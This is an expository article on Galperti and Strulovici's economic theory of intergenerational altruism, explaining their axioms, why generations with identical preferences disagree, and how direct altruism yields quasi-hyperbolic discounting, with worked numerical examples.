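# Galperti and Strulovici's theory of intergenerational altruism and discounting

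## What it means to care about later generations' well-being

Intergenerational altruism is people's concern for those who will live after them. It helps to explain why parents leave bequests, and it matters in debates about national saving, public debt and climate policy, where one generation gives something up and much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, the economists Galperti and Strulovici (2017) study concern for the whole well-being of every later generation, including any part that comes from caring about people later still. Their main result is that such concern makes generations with identical preferences disagree about the same plan. In its simplest form, it also leads to quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a generation discounts everyone after itself by an extra factor, rather than the exponential discounting that economists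 usually assume.

### Streams and discount factors

Time in the model is discrete and infinite, with one generation per period. A consumption stream c = (c₀, c₁, c₂, …) lists what each generation consumes, beginning with the present one, generation 0. Each entry can be a single number or a basket of goods for a whole lifetime. There is no uncertainty, and generation 0 compares streams as though it could impose any of them on all its descendants. Its ancestors' consumption does not affect its ranking.

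The number u(cₜ) is generation t's consumption utility: what it gets from its own consumption alone. Exponential discounting adds these numbers up with weights that shrink by the same factor δ, between 0 and 1, at every step:

U(c) = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

With δ = 0.9, a unit of consumption utility counts for 1 in generation 0, 0.9 in generation 1, 0.81 in generation 2, and about 0.35 in generation 10. Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in 1937 for one person's choices over time. He assumed a constant discount rate for simplicity and stressed that the assumption was arbitrary, as Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002) recall in *Discounting and Future Selves*.

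Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave discounting a better foundation. He began with a ranking of consumption streams and looked for conditions that would imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. He used five: the ranking is continuous, it depends on the first generation's consumption, consumption in one period does not affect how one ranks consumption in the others, there is a best and a worst stream, and the ranking is stationary. Stationarity means that delaying two streams by one period and putting the same consumption before each does not change which is preferred. In an example from *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on HET Website about the history of economic thought, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

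### Axioms and representation theorems

In this tradition, an axiom on preferences is a condition on which streams a person would choose over others. It doesn't mention utilities or discount factors because they can't be observed directly, while choices can, at least in principle. A representation theorem proves that a ranking satisfies a list of axioms exactly when some formula of a given form reproduces the ranking by always giving the preferred stream the higher number.

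Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, proved a theorem of this kind for exponential discounting. (Koopmans's own axioms unintentionally implied that utility must be bounded.) Apart from technical conditions, their theorem assumes only stationarity and that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what comes afterwards. These conditions determine δ uniquely, and they determine u except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. Anyone who rejects exponential discounting must reject at least one of the axioms, so the theorem helps identify what they disagree with.

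### Pure and direct altruism

Galperti and Strulovici's running example involves a grandmother, her son, and his daughter. The grandmother's altruism is pure if she values her descendants' well-being, which combines the utility they get from their own consumption with the utility they get from their concern for those after them. It is paternalistic if she cares only about the utility they get from their own consumption. If the son gives up holidays to pay for his daughter's schooling, a paternalistic grandmother counts his lost holidays and, separately, whatever the girl gains. A purely altruistic grandmother also counts her son's satisfaction at how his daughter is doing. In *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) defend pure altruism by arguing that a truly altruistic generation would let other generations evaluate their own welfare.

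Pure altruism can be direct or indirect. The grandmother's altruism is direct if the well-being of every later generation affects her own in its own right. It is indirect if only her son's does, so that her granddaughter counts only to the extent that the girl's fortunes affect him. Galperti and Strulovici mention intermediate cases, such as caring directly about children and grandchildren but not later generations, and set them aside.

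Exponential discounting turns out to be indirect. Everything after the first term in the formula contains at least one δ, so one can take it out as a common factor:

U(c) = u(c₀) + δ[u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …] = u(c₀) + δU(c₁, c₂, …)

The bracketed term is the son's well-being, calculated by the same formula from his own position. The formula includes nothing else about the future. For example, suppose δ = 0.9 and everyone after the granddaughter has a consumption utility of zero.

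| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's consumption utility | 10 | 10 |
| Son's consumption utility | 6 | 8.7 |
| Granddaughter's consumption utility | 8 | 5 |
| Granddaughter's well-being | 8 | 5 |
| Son's well-being | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Grandmother's well-being | 21.88 | 21.88 |

Stream B gives the son more and his daughter less, by just enough to leave him indifferent between the streams. The grandmother is then indifferent too, even though her granddaughter's well-being has dropped from 8 to 5. If she also cared directly about her granddaughter at all, she would prefer stream A, and she and her son would no longer agree.

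In a footnote, Galperti and Strulovici give another reading of the same formula, in which the grandmother cares about each descendant directly but ignores that they are altruistic too. She then takes her son's well-being in stream A to be 6, not 13.2, and her granddaughter's to be 8. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.81 and adding her own 10 again gives 21.88. Sáez-Martí and Weibull, writing about one person's future selves, call this kind of neglect "second-order myopia". The grandmother's choices between streams cannot reveal which reading is true of her, because both produce the same ranking.

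Galperti and Strulovici (2013) find both readings unsatisfactory in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, an earlier working paper about a single person. In their example, someone has just won a trip to Hawaii, two weeks away, and nothing else of note will happen before it. Under exponential discounting, the trip is worth δ²u to her today and will be worth δu in a week. If today's self cares only about what next week's self consumes, she sees nothing of value in that week, although next week's self will be looking forward to the trip. They call this logically inconsistent, which seems too strong. A grandmother can know that her son worries about his daughter and still hold, without contradiction, that only consumption should count in her own ranking. Her preference is paternalistic. Their objection to the indirect reading is more persuasive. They grant that it is consistent, but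 see no reason why a person should care directly only about her next self, and about later selves only through that one.

### Five axioms and the general formula

Galperti and Strulovici start with four axioms that do little more than make the ranking well behaved.

1. *Weak order*: generation 0 can compare any two streams, and its comparisons are transitive.
2. *Continuity*: if generation 0 strictly prefers one stream to another, sufficiently small changes to either do not overturn the preference.
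3. *Future constant-flow dominance*: for any stream there is some consumption so poor that giving it to every later generation would be no better than the stream, and some consumption so good that giving it to all of them would be no worse.
4. *Non-triviality*: generation 0's own consumption makes a difference to its ranking, and so does consumption after it.

Axioms 1 to 3 guarantee that there is a continuous function U that ranks streams as generation 0 does. Galperti and Strulovici call U(c) generation 0's well-being. U₁ is the value of the same function for the stream from generation 1 onward, (c₁, c₂, …), U₂ is its value for the stream from generation 2 onward, and so on.

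Axiom 5, *pure altruism*, is more substantive. Suppose two consumption streams give generation 0 the same consumption, and generation 0 thinks every later generation would be indifferent between the streams from its own time onward. Then generation 0 must also be indifferent between the two streams.

It helps to look at a preference that breaks the axiom. Let each generation simply add up its own consumption and that of the next three, so that U = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃, with negative numbers standing for consumption below some normal level. (The authors use this sum in a footnote for a different purpose.) Now compare two streams:

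a = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, …)

b = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, …)

Generation 0 consumes 1 in both streams. From generation 1 onward, any four neighbouring entries in either stream sum to zero, so every later generation has a well-being of 0 in both. But generation 0's well-being is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 in stream a and 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 in stream b. Generation 0 therefore cares what each of its descendants consumes, beyond how well off they are, which Axiom 5 forbids.

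Axioms 1 to 5 hold exactly when one can write generation 0's well-being as

U(c) = V(c₀, U₁, U₂, U₃, …)

where V is some function that responds to c₀ and to the well-being of at least one later generation. The main step of the proof is short. Sort all streams into groups, so that within a group generation 0's consumption is the same and so is the well-being of each later generation. By Axiom 5, generation 0 is indifferent among all the streams in a group, so each group has a single value of U, and V is the rule that assigns the value to the group. There is no circularity in having U on both sides of the equation, because Axioms 1 to 3 have already established that U exists. The well-beings inside V cannot vary freely, however. U₁ depends on U₂, which depends on U₃, and it may be impossible to give generation 1 its highest well-being without giving everyone after it theirs.

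The formula is very general. Koopmans's model is the special case V(c₀, U₁), and exponential discounting is a special case of that. In Koopmans's model, generation 0 must be indifferent whenever generation 1 is, whereas Axiom 5 requires indifference only when all later generations are indifferent, which allows direct altruism. Galperti and Strulovici point out in the working paper that V could at this stage fall when some later generation's well-being rises, so benevolence requires further assumptions.

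### Projection

Every U in the formula is the same function, generation 0's own. To judge how well off generation 5 would be, generation 0 imagines itself facing generation 5's stream and applies its present preferences. Galperti and Strulovici call this projection and give two reasons for it. Generation 0 may not know what people born many years from now will want, so its own preferences may be its best guess. Or it may have no reason to expect their preferences to differ systematically from its own, for instance because it thinks its preferences rest on sensible principles that later generations will also adopt.

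Projection is slightly at odds with the other name for pure altruism, "nonpaternalistic". A grandmother who projects does respect her granddaughter's whole well-being, but she assumes that her granddaughter wants what she herself would want in her place. If the real granddaughter has other tastes, or cares less about her own children, the formula does not reflect this. Galperti and Strulovici accept that a projection may be false. This does not matter for describing generation 0's choices, since the formula concerns only how generation 0 sees things. It matters more for comparisons between generations, where Galperti and Strulovici assume that the projection is correct and treat it as a benchmark. Millner (2016) finds that existing derivations of exponential or quasi-hyperbolic discounting from pure altruism, in models where all generations have the same preferences, are not robust when preferences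 differ.

### How the idea developed

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced quasi-hyperbolic weights to describe "imperfectly" altruistic generations. They kept the term "perfect altruism" for the exponential case, which they associated with evenness, meaning that a generation trades its own consumption against its successor's on the same terms as it would trade any later generation's consumption against the next generation's.

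Also in 1968, Richard Zeckhauser and the physicist Stephen Fels wrote a discussion paper about generations that value one another's total utilities. Forty years later, long after Fels's death, Zeckhauser published an article that drew heavily on it. In the article, Fels and Zeckhauser reduce this "total altruism" to weights on consumption utility alone and conclude that it is incompatible with perfect altruism. Sáez-Martí and Weibull reply that exponential discounting can be expressed in total utilities by placing weight δ on well-being in the next period and zero on well-being in every period after that. Both results hold, because Zeckhauser and Fels had placed positive weights on all later generations, which excludes the case that Sáez-Martí and Weibull describe. In the published version of their reply, *Discounting and altruism to future decision-makers* (2005), Sáez-Martí and Weibull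 examine more broadly which discount functions are consistent with pure altruism, and find that many, but not all, of those in use are.

These papers supplied the algebra connecting quasi-hyperbolic discounting to concern for all later well-being, but no axioms specifying what a person's choices must look like for the algebra to apply. Galperti and Strulovici took up that problem in a working paper first drafted in 2011. It deals with one person's successive selves and already includes Axiom 5, though without a name. In their 2017 article, they recast the selves as generations. Projection is a larger assumption there, since most people know better what they will want next year than what their great-grandchildren will want.

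Galperti and Strulovici argue that quasi-hyperbolic discounting captures the deeper altruism, because a grandmother who discounts exponentially cares about her granddaughter only through her son. Phelps and Pollak had instead applied the label "perfect altruism" to exponential discounting. Their label is correct on their own definition, because by "perfect" they meant that a generation gives itself no special place in the trade-offs, which is different from how many of its descendants it cares about directly.

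## Why generations with the same preferences disagree

A grandmother who cares directly about her granddaughter will sometimes want her son to give up more for the girl than he is willing to. This can happen even when the grandmother and her son have exactly the same preferences, each defined relative to their own generation.

Suppose the family line ends with the granddaughter. Everyone puts a weight of 0.3 on their child's well-being and 0.18 on their grandchild's, if they have one:

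U₂ = u₂

U₁ = u₁ + 0.3U₂

U₀ = u₀ + 0.3U₁ + 0.18U₂

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives U₀ = u₀ + 0.3u₁ + 0.27u₂. Of the 0.27 weight on the granddaughter's consumption utility, 0.09 comes through the son (0.3 × 0.3) and 0.18 is direct.

Suppose the son can give up 1 unit of consumption utility so that his daughter gains 2. His well-being would change by −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, so he refuses. His mother's would change by −0.3 + 0.27 × 2 = +0.24, so she approves. She takes his loss of 0.4 into account, which lowers her well-being by 0.12, but her granddaughter's gain of 2 directly raises it by 0.36.

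Without the 0.18 term, her altruism would be indirect. Her well-being would change by 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, and she would agree with him.

The son and his mother disagree whenever his daughter would gain between 1.11 and 3.33 units for each unit he gives up. His mother wants him to make the exchange, and he refuses. She would also refuse in his place, because giving up 1 unit so that he could gain 2 would change her well-being by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4.

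### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

Economists have three terms for properties that are easy to run together here.

- *Koopmans's stationarity* is, as before, a condition on one generation's ranking: putting the same consumption in front of two streams does not change which of them generation 0 prefers.
- *Time consistency* is a condition on the rankings of all generations together. If two streams give the same consumption to generation t and everyone else before generation t + s, then generation t prefers one of them exactly when generation t + s prefers what remains of it. This must hold for every t and every s of at least 1.
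- *Time invariance* means that all generations have the same ranking, each applying it to streams that begin with its own consumption.

In the definition of stationarity, generation 0 makes both comparisons, imagining that it receives the later stream itself. A grandmother's ranking can therefore be stationary even if her son is a spendthrift who cares about nobody, though the two of them are then unlikely to be time consistent. Koopmans and two co-authors stressed this point in 1964, in a passage that Galperti and Strulovici quote. They wrote, "All postulates are concerned with only one ordering", and said that whether preferences change as time passes was outside their study.

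Any two of the three properties nevertheless imply the third, as Halevy (2015) proved in *Time Consistency* for preferences over dated payments. For example, suppose a grandmother and her son agree about everything that comes after her, and he ranks things from his position as she does from hers. Then she must rank what comes after her as she would in his position, which is stationarity. So generations with the same preferences must disagree about something if those preferences are not stationary.

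In a blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own. In his example, someone's preferences about drinking wine on a particular day violate stationarity, but the person never disagrees with their future self. He thinks stationarity looks compelling because time consistency has some appeal and implies stationarity when combined with an apparently harmless assumption. In Halevy's case, that assumption is time invariance.

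That assumption may not be harmless. Halevy asked students in Vancouver whether they would rather have $100 immediately or some amount between $99 and $110 a week later. He also asked them to choose between the same payments with both delayed by four weeks, and repeated the question when the four weeks were up. At least half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students also made stationary choices, so their preferences must have changed in the meantime. An experiment with small sums over a few weeks is weak evidence about generations, but it shows that inconsistent choices need not come from a built-in bias towards the present.

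### Present-generation bias

The grandmother in the example asks more of her son than of herself. Galperti and Strulovici call this present-generation bias and define it for any kind of consumption. Take two consumption levels, x and y, where x is better for generation 0 whatever comes afterwards. Suppose generation 0 is indifferent between a later generation keeping x and that generation dropping to y so that the next one can move from x̂ to ŷ. Generation 0 has present-generation bias if, in every such case, it would strictly prefer to keep x itself rather than make the same exchange with its own child.

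Their Proposition 2 is that direct pure altruism always produces this bias if generation 0's well-being rises with the well-being of every later generation. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the grandmother is exactly indifferent, which in the example happens when the granddaughter gains 10/9 for each unit her father gives up.

The father's sacrifice alone would make the grandmother worse off. By assumption she is indifferent to the exchange, so her granddaughter's gain must make up for it. If the father were no worse off overall, one of her descendants would have gained and none would have lost, and she would favour the exchange. The father must therefore be worse off, and in the example he loses 1 − 0.3 × 10/9 = 2/3. Because the grandmother judges his position by her own preferences, she too would refuse the exchange in his place. The proof also covers exchanges in which the generation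 that benefits comes much later than the one that makes the sacrifice.

Earlier work by Fels and Zeckhauser and by Sáez-Martí and Weibull had established the bias only where generation 0 adds up later well-being using fixed weights. Proposition 2 requires no particular formula for V. It does not require separability, the condition that the well-being of some generations has no effect on how generation 0 trades off the well-being of others. It also does not require altruism stationarity, a condition on how generation 0 ranks futures when one generation drops out of the sequence.

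### When generations can agree

Present-generation bias is a fact about one generation's ranking, whereas Proposition 4 concerns the whole sequence. If all generations have the same purely altruistic preferences, they are time consistent exactly when

V(c₀, U₁, U₂, …) = V(c₀, U₁)

and V is strictly increasing in U₁. In other words, their altruism must be indirect.

In their *Supplement to "A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism"*, Galperti and Strulovici (2017) prove, without assuming separability or altruism stationarity, that preferences are time consistent if and only if each generation cares about later ones only through its immediate successor. If the grandmother cares about the future only through her son, then for a given level of her own consumption she is better off whenever he is, so the two agree. Repeating the step from parent to child extends the agreement to any number of generations.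 Conversely, time consistency requires that she be indifferent between two streams that give her the same consumption whenever her son is indifferent between them. This holds however differently his descendants fare under the two streams, so their well-being (U₂, U₃ and so on) can affect hers only through his.

In the earlier table, the son is indifferent between streams A and B. If B gave him slightly more consumption, he would strictly prefer it, while a directly altruistic grandmother would still prefer A. Galperti and Strulovici note that for this conflict to arise, she only needs to care directly about the next generation and at least one other.

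Dropping time invariance might seem to avoid the result. Millner and Heal recommend something similar for the preferences of a whole society in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They point out that these preferences can be time consistent if they vary over time, and argue that time-invariant ones are often problematic anyway.

In the family of three, dropping time invariance doesn't help much. Suppose the son puts a weight of 0.9 on his daughter's well-being. He now makes exactly the trade-offs that his mother wanted when she assumed his weight was 0.3, since 0.27/0.3 = 0.9. But once she learns his actual weight, her weight on the girl's consumption utility rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.45, which is 1.5 times her weight on his. Whatever weight he puts on his daughter relative to himself, his mother's will be higher by 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, so they can agree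 only if she is wrong about him. The conflict therefore comes from her direct concern for the girl, and time invariance in Proposition 4 ensures that each generation is right about its descendants' preferences.

### Disagreement without irrationality

Galperti and Strulovici argue that if people care about the well-being of generations beyond their children, and expect their descendants to do the same, time inconsistency between generations should be "the norm, not the exception". Economists usually treat consistency as the normal case. Galperti and Strulovici also deny that the inconsistency is a sign of irrationality. Some other explanations attribute present bias to temptation or to undue attention to whatever is most vivid, but in this model each generation foresees what its descendants will want and takes it fully into account. This weakens one common argument for having a planner overrule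 the living generation, though there may be others.

The argument seems right, and it is easier to accept for generations than for one person's successive selves. Someone who abandons her own plan every Monday may well have a problem, but there is nothing wrong with a mother and son wanting different things. However, short-sighted behaviour does not show that people are directly altruistic. A paternalistic grandmother who counts only consumption could equally have the weights 1, 0.3 and 0.27, and people who care little about their descendants will also save little for them.

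Generations can also disagree because their preferences differ. Galperti and Strulovici mention a generation that wants high fossil fuel consumption for itself and everyone after it, followed by one that wants low consumption throughout. With direct altruism, generations disagree even though they have the same preferences, because each thinks its successors favour themselves too much.

A family can still have a workable plan when its generations disagree. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2023), in *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency*, take the inconsistency as given and look for saving rules that every generation would follow. Each rule tells a generation how much to save from the resources it inherits, and must be its best choice given the rules that later generations will use. They prove that such rules exist for a broad class of altruistic preferences, without requiring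 separability or altruism stationarity, but their proof requires some randomness in how savings turn into the next generation's resources. The resulting plan is stable, but it may not be the one that any generation would impose if it could bind the others.

### Caring about ancestors

So far, nobody in the model has cared about their parents. Galperti and Strulovici find that adding this concern doesn't make the grandmother value her own consumption more, even though her descendants would now be pleased when she does well.

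With two generations, the son's concern for his mother does not change the relative weights she puts on their consumption utilities. Suppose the grandmother puts a weight of 0.5 on her son's well-being, and he puts 0.4 on hers. Then U₀ = u₀ + 0.5U₁ and U₁ = u₁ + 0.4U₀, so U₀ = 1.25u₀ + 0.625u₁. His consumption utility still counts half as much as hers. Her own consumption now pleases him, which pleases her, but his consumption has the same effect because it also makes her better off, so both weights grow in the same proportion.

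With three generations, the weights shift towards the descendants. Suppose that concern for someone two steps away is the square of concern for someone one step away:

U₀ = u₀ + 0.5U₁ + 0.25U₂

U₁ = u₁ + 0.5U₂ + 0.4U₀

U₂ = u₂ + 0.4U₁ + 0.16U₀

If nobody cared about their ancestors, the grandmother's weights on u₁ and u₂ relative to u₀ would both be 0.5. In the full system, they are 0.75 and 0.625. The granddaughter and her father now care about each other, so a gain to either one raises the other's well-being, which in turn raises the first one's further. The grandmother values the well-being of both. Her own consumption doesn't benefit from this link in the same way.

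Concern for ancestors reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. Without that concern, the son would weigh his daughter's consumption utility at 0.5 of his own, and his mother would weigh the two equally. With it, he weighs his daughter's at 0.625 of his own, and his mother weighs it at 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83, of his. If he could give up 1 unit so that his daughter gained 1.4, he would still refuse and his mother would still approve. This is only one linear example, and Galperti and Strulovici do not offer axioms for concern about ancestors. One difficulty is that choices can hardly reveal how much people care about their ancestors' consumption when nothing can change it.

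### When generations overlap

In Galperti and Strulovici's model, one generation is gone before the next begins to consume. *Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) instead has each generation live for two periods, so the young of one generation overlap with the old of the previous one. People care directly about the well-being of their own parents and children, but no one else's. Under these assumptions, they are biased toward the future rather than the present.

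Suppose people put a weight of 0.4 on their parents' well-being and 0.4 on their children's. Solving the system gives a young person the following weights on consumption utility:

| | Now | Next period | The period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The young | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the current period, a young person gives the old half as much weight as the young, because the old are her parents' generation and the young are her own. In every later period, she gives the old twice as much weight as the young. She is therefore reluctant to support the old now but wants the young to support the old in future, starting when she is old herself.

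Gonzalez and colleagues call this future bias. She would rather the old receive a given benefit next period than now, but if both dates were one period later, she would choose the earlier one. The bias appears whether people care more about their parents or about their children. It disappears in old age, when a person's role will not change again.

A government that gives any weight to the young has the same bias. With a standard form of utility, it discounts total consumption by the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β above 1, whereas β is 1/3 in the first family of three. Such a government expects its successors to give the old too little, so it may try to bind them by setting up a pension scheme funded by current workers. The published version, *Intergenerational altruism with future bias* (2018), keeps this explanation of public pensions.

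The models differ in two assumptions, but the overlap between generations creates the future bias. Gonzalez and colleagues obtain this bias even when nobody is altruistic, since a selfish young person gives nothing to today's old and still wants support later. If old-age consumption contributes no utility in their formula, the overlap no longer matters and the formula reduces to ordinary exponential discounting. Present-generation bias comes from direct concern for grandchildren and later descendants, which their model leaves out. In a population with both overlapping lives and that wider concern, the two biases would work in opposite directions, and neither paper shows which would be stronger.

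## The axioms that fix the discount factors

The results about disagreement hold for almost any rule V by which a generation's well-being depends on its descendants' well-being, so they don't determine how much weight generation 0 puts on, say, generation 10. To narrow V down, Galperti and Strulovici add three axioms about how generation 0 compares its descendants, then a fourth that leads to quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

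### Separability, monotonicity and altruism stationarity

Axiom 6 is *intergenerational separability*. The grandmother's enjoyment of her own consumption does not depend on how well off her descendants are, and the well-being of some descendants does not affect how she trades off the well-being of others. If she would accept a certain loss of well-being for her son in return for a certain gain for her granddaughter when her great-grandchildren are well off, she would accept the same exchange when they are badly off. The axiom covers only well-being. What her great-grandchildren consume can still affect how she trades off her son's consumption against her granddaughter's, because it changes how well off both of them are.

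Axiom 7, *monotonicity*, has two parts. First, the grandmother is better off if her son's well-being rises and everyone else's stays the same. Second, if she prefers the beginning of one stream to the beginning of another, however long the beginnings are and whatever common future follows them, then she prefers the whole of the first stream. Nothing infinitely far away can therefore overturn her ranking.

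Axiom 8 is *altruism stationarity*. Suppose two streams give the grandmother the same consumption, and she thinks her son would be indifferent between them. If she still prefers one, it must be because of her granddaughter or later descendants. Axiom 8 requires her to rank the streams the same way after the son is removed from both and everyone after him moves one generation closer to her.

Koopmans's stationarity conflicts with Axiom 8 because it makes the grandmother indifferent whenever she thinks her son is. In the earlier table, where δ = 0.9, both of them are indifferent between streams A and B. If the son drops out, his daughter becomes next in line, and the grandmother's well-being is 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2 in stream A and 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 in stream B. She now prefers A, and Axiom 8 forbids this change from indifference to preference.

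Exponential discounting satisfies the first seven axioms, so the choice between the two kinds of stationarity separates direct from indirect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici call Koopmans's condition "unduly restrictive and unrealistic".

### The additive formula

According to Theorem 3, Axioms 1 to 8 hold exactly when one can write generation 0's well-being as

U(c) = u(c₀) + αG(U₁) + α²G(U₂) + α³G(U₃) + …

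The first term is generation 0's consumption utility. The altruism function G converts a later generation's well-being into utility for generation 0. It is the same for every generation and always increases with that well-being. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which concern is multiplied with each further generation. Galperti and Strulovici mention Rogers's (1994) evolutionary explanation for this decline, which is that people share fewer genes, on average, with each successive generation of descendants.

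Generation 0's choices determine α uniquely. They determine u except for its zero point and unit, and once these are fixed, they also determine G. G must be bounded, so a generation cannot become infinitely happy or unhappy through altruism alone, although consumption utility can be unbounded.

The formula still contains exponential discounting, but the constant factor now applies to the utility generation 0 gets from later generations' well-being rather than to their consumption utility.

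The proof is hard because well-beings cannot vary independently. Gérard Debreu and Koopmans had shown how to represent separable preferences as sums, but their theorems require that each quantity can change while the others stay fixed. Here, anything that makes the granddaughter better off tends to make her father better off too. Galperti and Strulovici therefore start with small changes. If the granddaughter gains slightly, a slight cut in her father's consumption can keep his well-being unchanged, so the older theorems apply in a small region around any stream. Each region has its own sum, unique except for its zero point and unit. Because the regions overlap, they can match the sums' scales and join them into a single formula.

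### From well-being to consumption utility

A discount factor is a weight on consumption utility, so it takes another step to get from α and G to the discount factors. Galperti and Strulovici define the discount factor for generation t as the rate at which generation 0 would trade its own consumption utility for generation t's, when the amounts are small. Writing dₜ for this rate and G′ for the slope of G, Proposition 3 gives d₁ = αG′(U₁) and, once one multiplies out a sum in the original formula,

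dₜ = αᵗ × G′(Uₜ) × [1 + G′(U₁)] × [1 + G′(U₂)] × … × [1 + G′(Uₜ₋₁)]

for every later generation.

If the granddaughter's consumption utility rises slightly, her well-being rises by the same amount, and her grandmother benefits in two ways. The grandmother's direct concern for the girl contributes α²G′(U₂) per unit. Her son also gains αG′(U₂), and she gains αG′(U₁) for each unit he gains. The two effects sum to α²G′(U₂)[1 + G′(U₁)]. A gain to a more distant descendant can pass through each generation in between or skip it, so the formula has a bracket for each of those generations, with a 1 for skipping it and a G′ for passing through it. Every route from a descendant t generations away spans t generations in total, so αᵗ applies to all of them.

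### Why generation 0 always discounts

The average slope of G between any two levels of well-being must be less than (1 − α)/α. If G had a constant slope s and every generation's well-being rose by 1, concern for descendants alone would account for a rise of s(α + α² + α³ + …) = sα/(1 − α) in each generation. With α = 0.6, this is 1.5s, which reaches 1 when s = 2/3. At that slope, everyone could be better off without anyone consuming more, just because everyone after them was better off, and the formula would no longer determine how well off anyone is.

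The limit on the slope implies that changes in consumption affect generation 0 arbitrarily little if they occur far enough in the future. It also implies that generation 0 always discounts its descendants' consumption utility. If it had to assign one of two consumption levels to itself and the other to a later generation, it would always keep the better one. Galperti and Strulovici called this property "selfishness" in an earlier version of the article, *Pure Altruism and Time Inconsistency* (2015).

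The restriction is strong enough that the discount factor dₜ can never exceed 1 − α, because each bracket in the formula is at most 1/α. With α = 0.6, generation 0 values a unit of any later generation's consumption utility at most 0.4 times as much as a unit of its own.

This depends on the line of descendants having no end. With a finite number of generations, there is no infinite sum to bound, so G can be steeper, and generation 0 may give a near descendant's consumption utility more weight than its own. Suppose a grandmother's family line ends with her great-granddaughter, α is 0.6, and the slope of G is 2 at her son's level of well-being, 0.5 at her granddaughter's and 0.3 at her great-granddaughter's. The grandmother's discount factors are then 1.2, 0.54 and about 0.29. She would give up a unit of consumption utility so that her son could have it, but not so that her granddaughter could.

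Many parents would make that sacrifice for a child, but the infinite model excludes it because the total has to stay finite. Positive discounting in the model is therefore not evidence of how selfish altruistic people are.

### Richer and poorer futures

With exponential discounting, the weight on generation 10 is always δ¹⁰, but in the general formula it depends on how well off everyone up to generation 10 will be. Suppose G is concave, meaning that extra well-being for a descendant matters less to generation 0 the better off that descendant already is. Let α be 0.6, and let the slope of G be 0.3 at every level of well-being reached in a rich future and 0.5 at every level reached in a poor one.

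| | Rich future (slope 0.3) | Poor future (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on generation 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Weight on generation 2 | 0.140 | 0.27 |
| Weight on generation 10 | 0.019 | 0.116 |

The poor future gets 1.7 times as much weight as the rich future in generation 1 and 6 times as much in generation 10. The gap grows because every generation in between passes on less of the gain when it is rich. These weights apply to consumption utility, so they add to the effect of an extra dollar doing less for a rich person than for a poor one.

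In the 2015 version, Galperti and Strulovici prove that generation 0 discounts every later generation at least as heavily in a richer future as in a poorer one exactly when G is concave, meaning that its slope never increases with well-being. If G is convex, the effect reverses. They suggest that people with a concave G might become more willing to make sacrifices if they learned that living standards will rise more slowly than the historical trend implied, and that this could be tested. The axioms do not determine whether G is concave. Because G is bounded, it must eventually flatten out if well-being has no upper limit, but it could still be convex over the range that matters.

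Weights that depend on the stream complicate planning, because generation 0 cannot fix them first and then look for the best stream. The 2015 version nonetheless contains a workable method for dividing a fixed stock of resources, b, among all generations. Let A(b) be the highest value of G(U₁) + αG(U₂) + α²G(U₃) + … that generations 1 onward can produce from a stock of b. If generation 1 consumes c, its own well-being is u(c) + αA(b − c), and the remaining terms are worth αA(b − c). So A(b) is the largest value, over all possible c, of

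G(u(c) + αA(b − c)) + αA(b − c)

If G satisfies a slightly stricter version of the slope limit, this equation has exactly one bounded solution, which a computer can approximate. Later generations will generally want to change the resulting plan, so generation 0 must be able to bind them to it.

### The linear case

Under Axiom 10, *consumption independence*, one generation's consumption does not affect the weight of another's. The grandmother's trade-off between her own consumption and her son's does not depend on what his descendants consume, and her trade-off between her own consumption and his descendants' does not depend on what he consumes. (Axiom 9 is Koopmans's stationarity, which Galperti and Strulovici do not impose together with Axiom 8.)

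The first requirement already suggests why G must be a straight line. Her weight on her son's consumption utility is αG′(U₁), and U₁ depends on what his descendants consume. If G′ varied with U₁, so would her trade-off. So G has a constant slope γ, and Theorem 4 states that Axioms 1 to 8 and 10 hold exactly when one can write

U(c) = u(c₀) + γ(αU₁ + α²U₂ + α³U₃ + …)

with γ below (1 − α)/α. Because G has to be bounded, a straight line also requires consumption utility to be bounded. Putting γ into the discount-factor formula gives

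dₜ = αᵗγ(1 + γ)ᵗ⁻¹ = [γ/(1 + γ)] × [(1 + γ)α]ᵗ

This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, βδᵗ, with β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α. The limit on γ is equivalent to δ < 1. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, β is 1/3 and δ is 0.9.

| Generation | Weight on its well-being | Weight on its consumption utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.108 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.116 |

Direct concern for well-being falls by 40 percent with each generation, whereas the weight on consumption utility falls by only 10 percent per generation after generation 1. Moving a gain one generation further away multiplies its weight by 0.6 because of the added distance, and by 1.5 because one more person in between benefits from it. Nobody comes between generations 0 and 1, so the weight drops from 1 to 0.3. The β in the formula accounts for this larger first drop and produces the present-generation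 bias described earlier.

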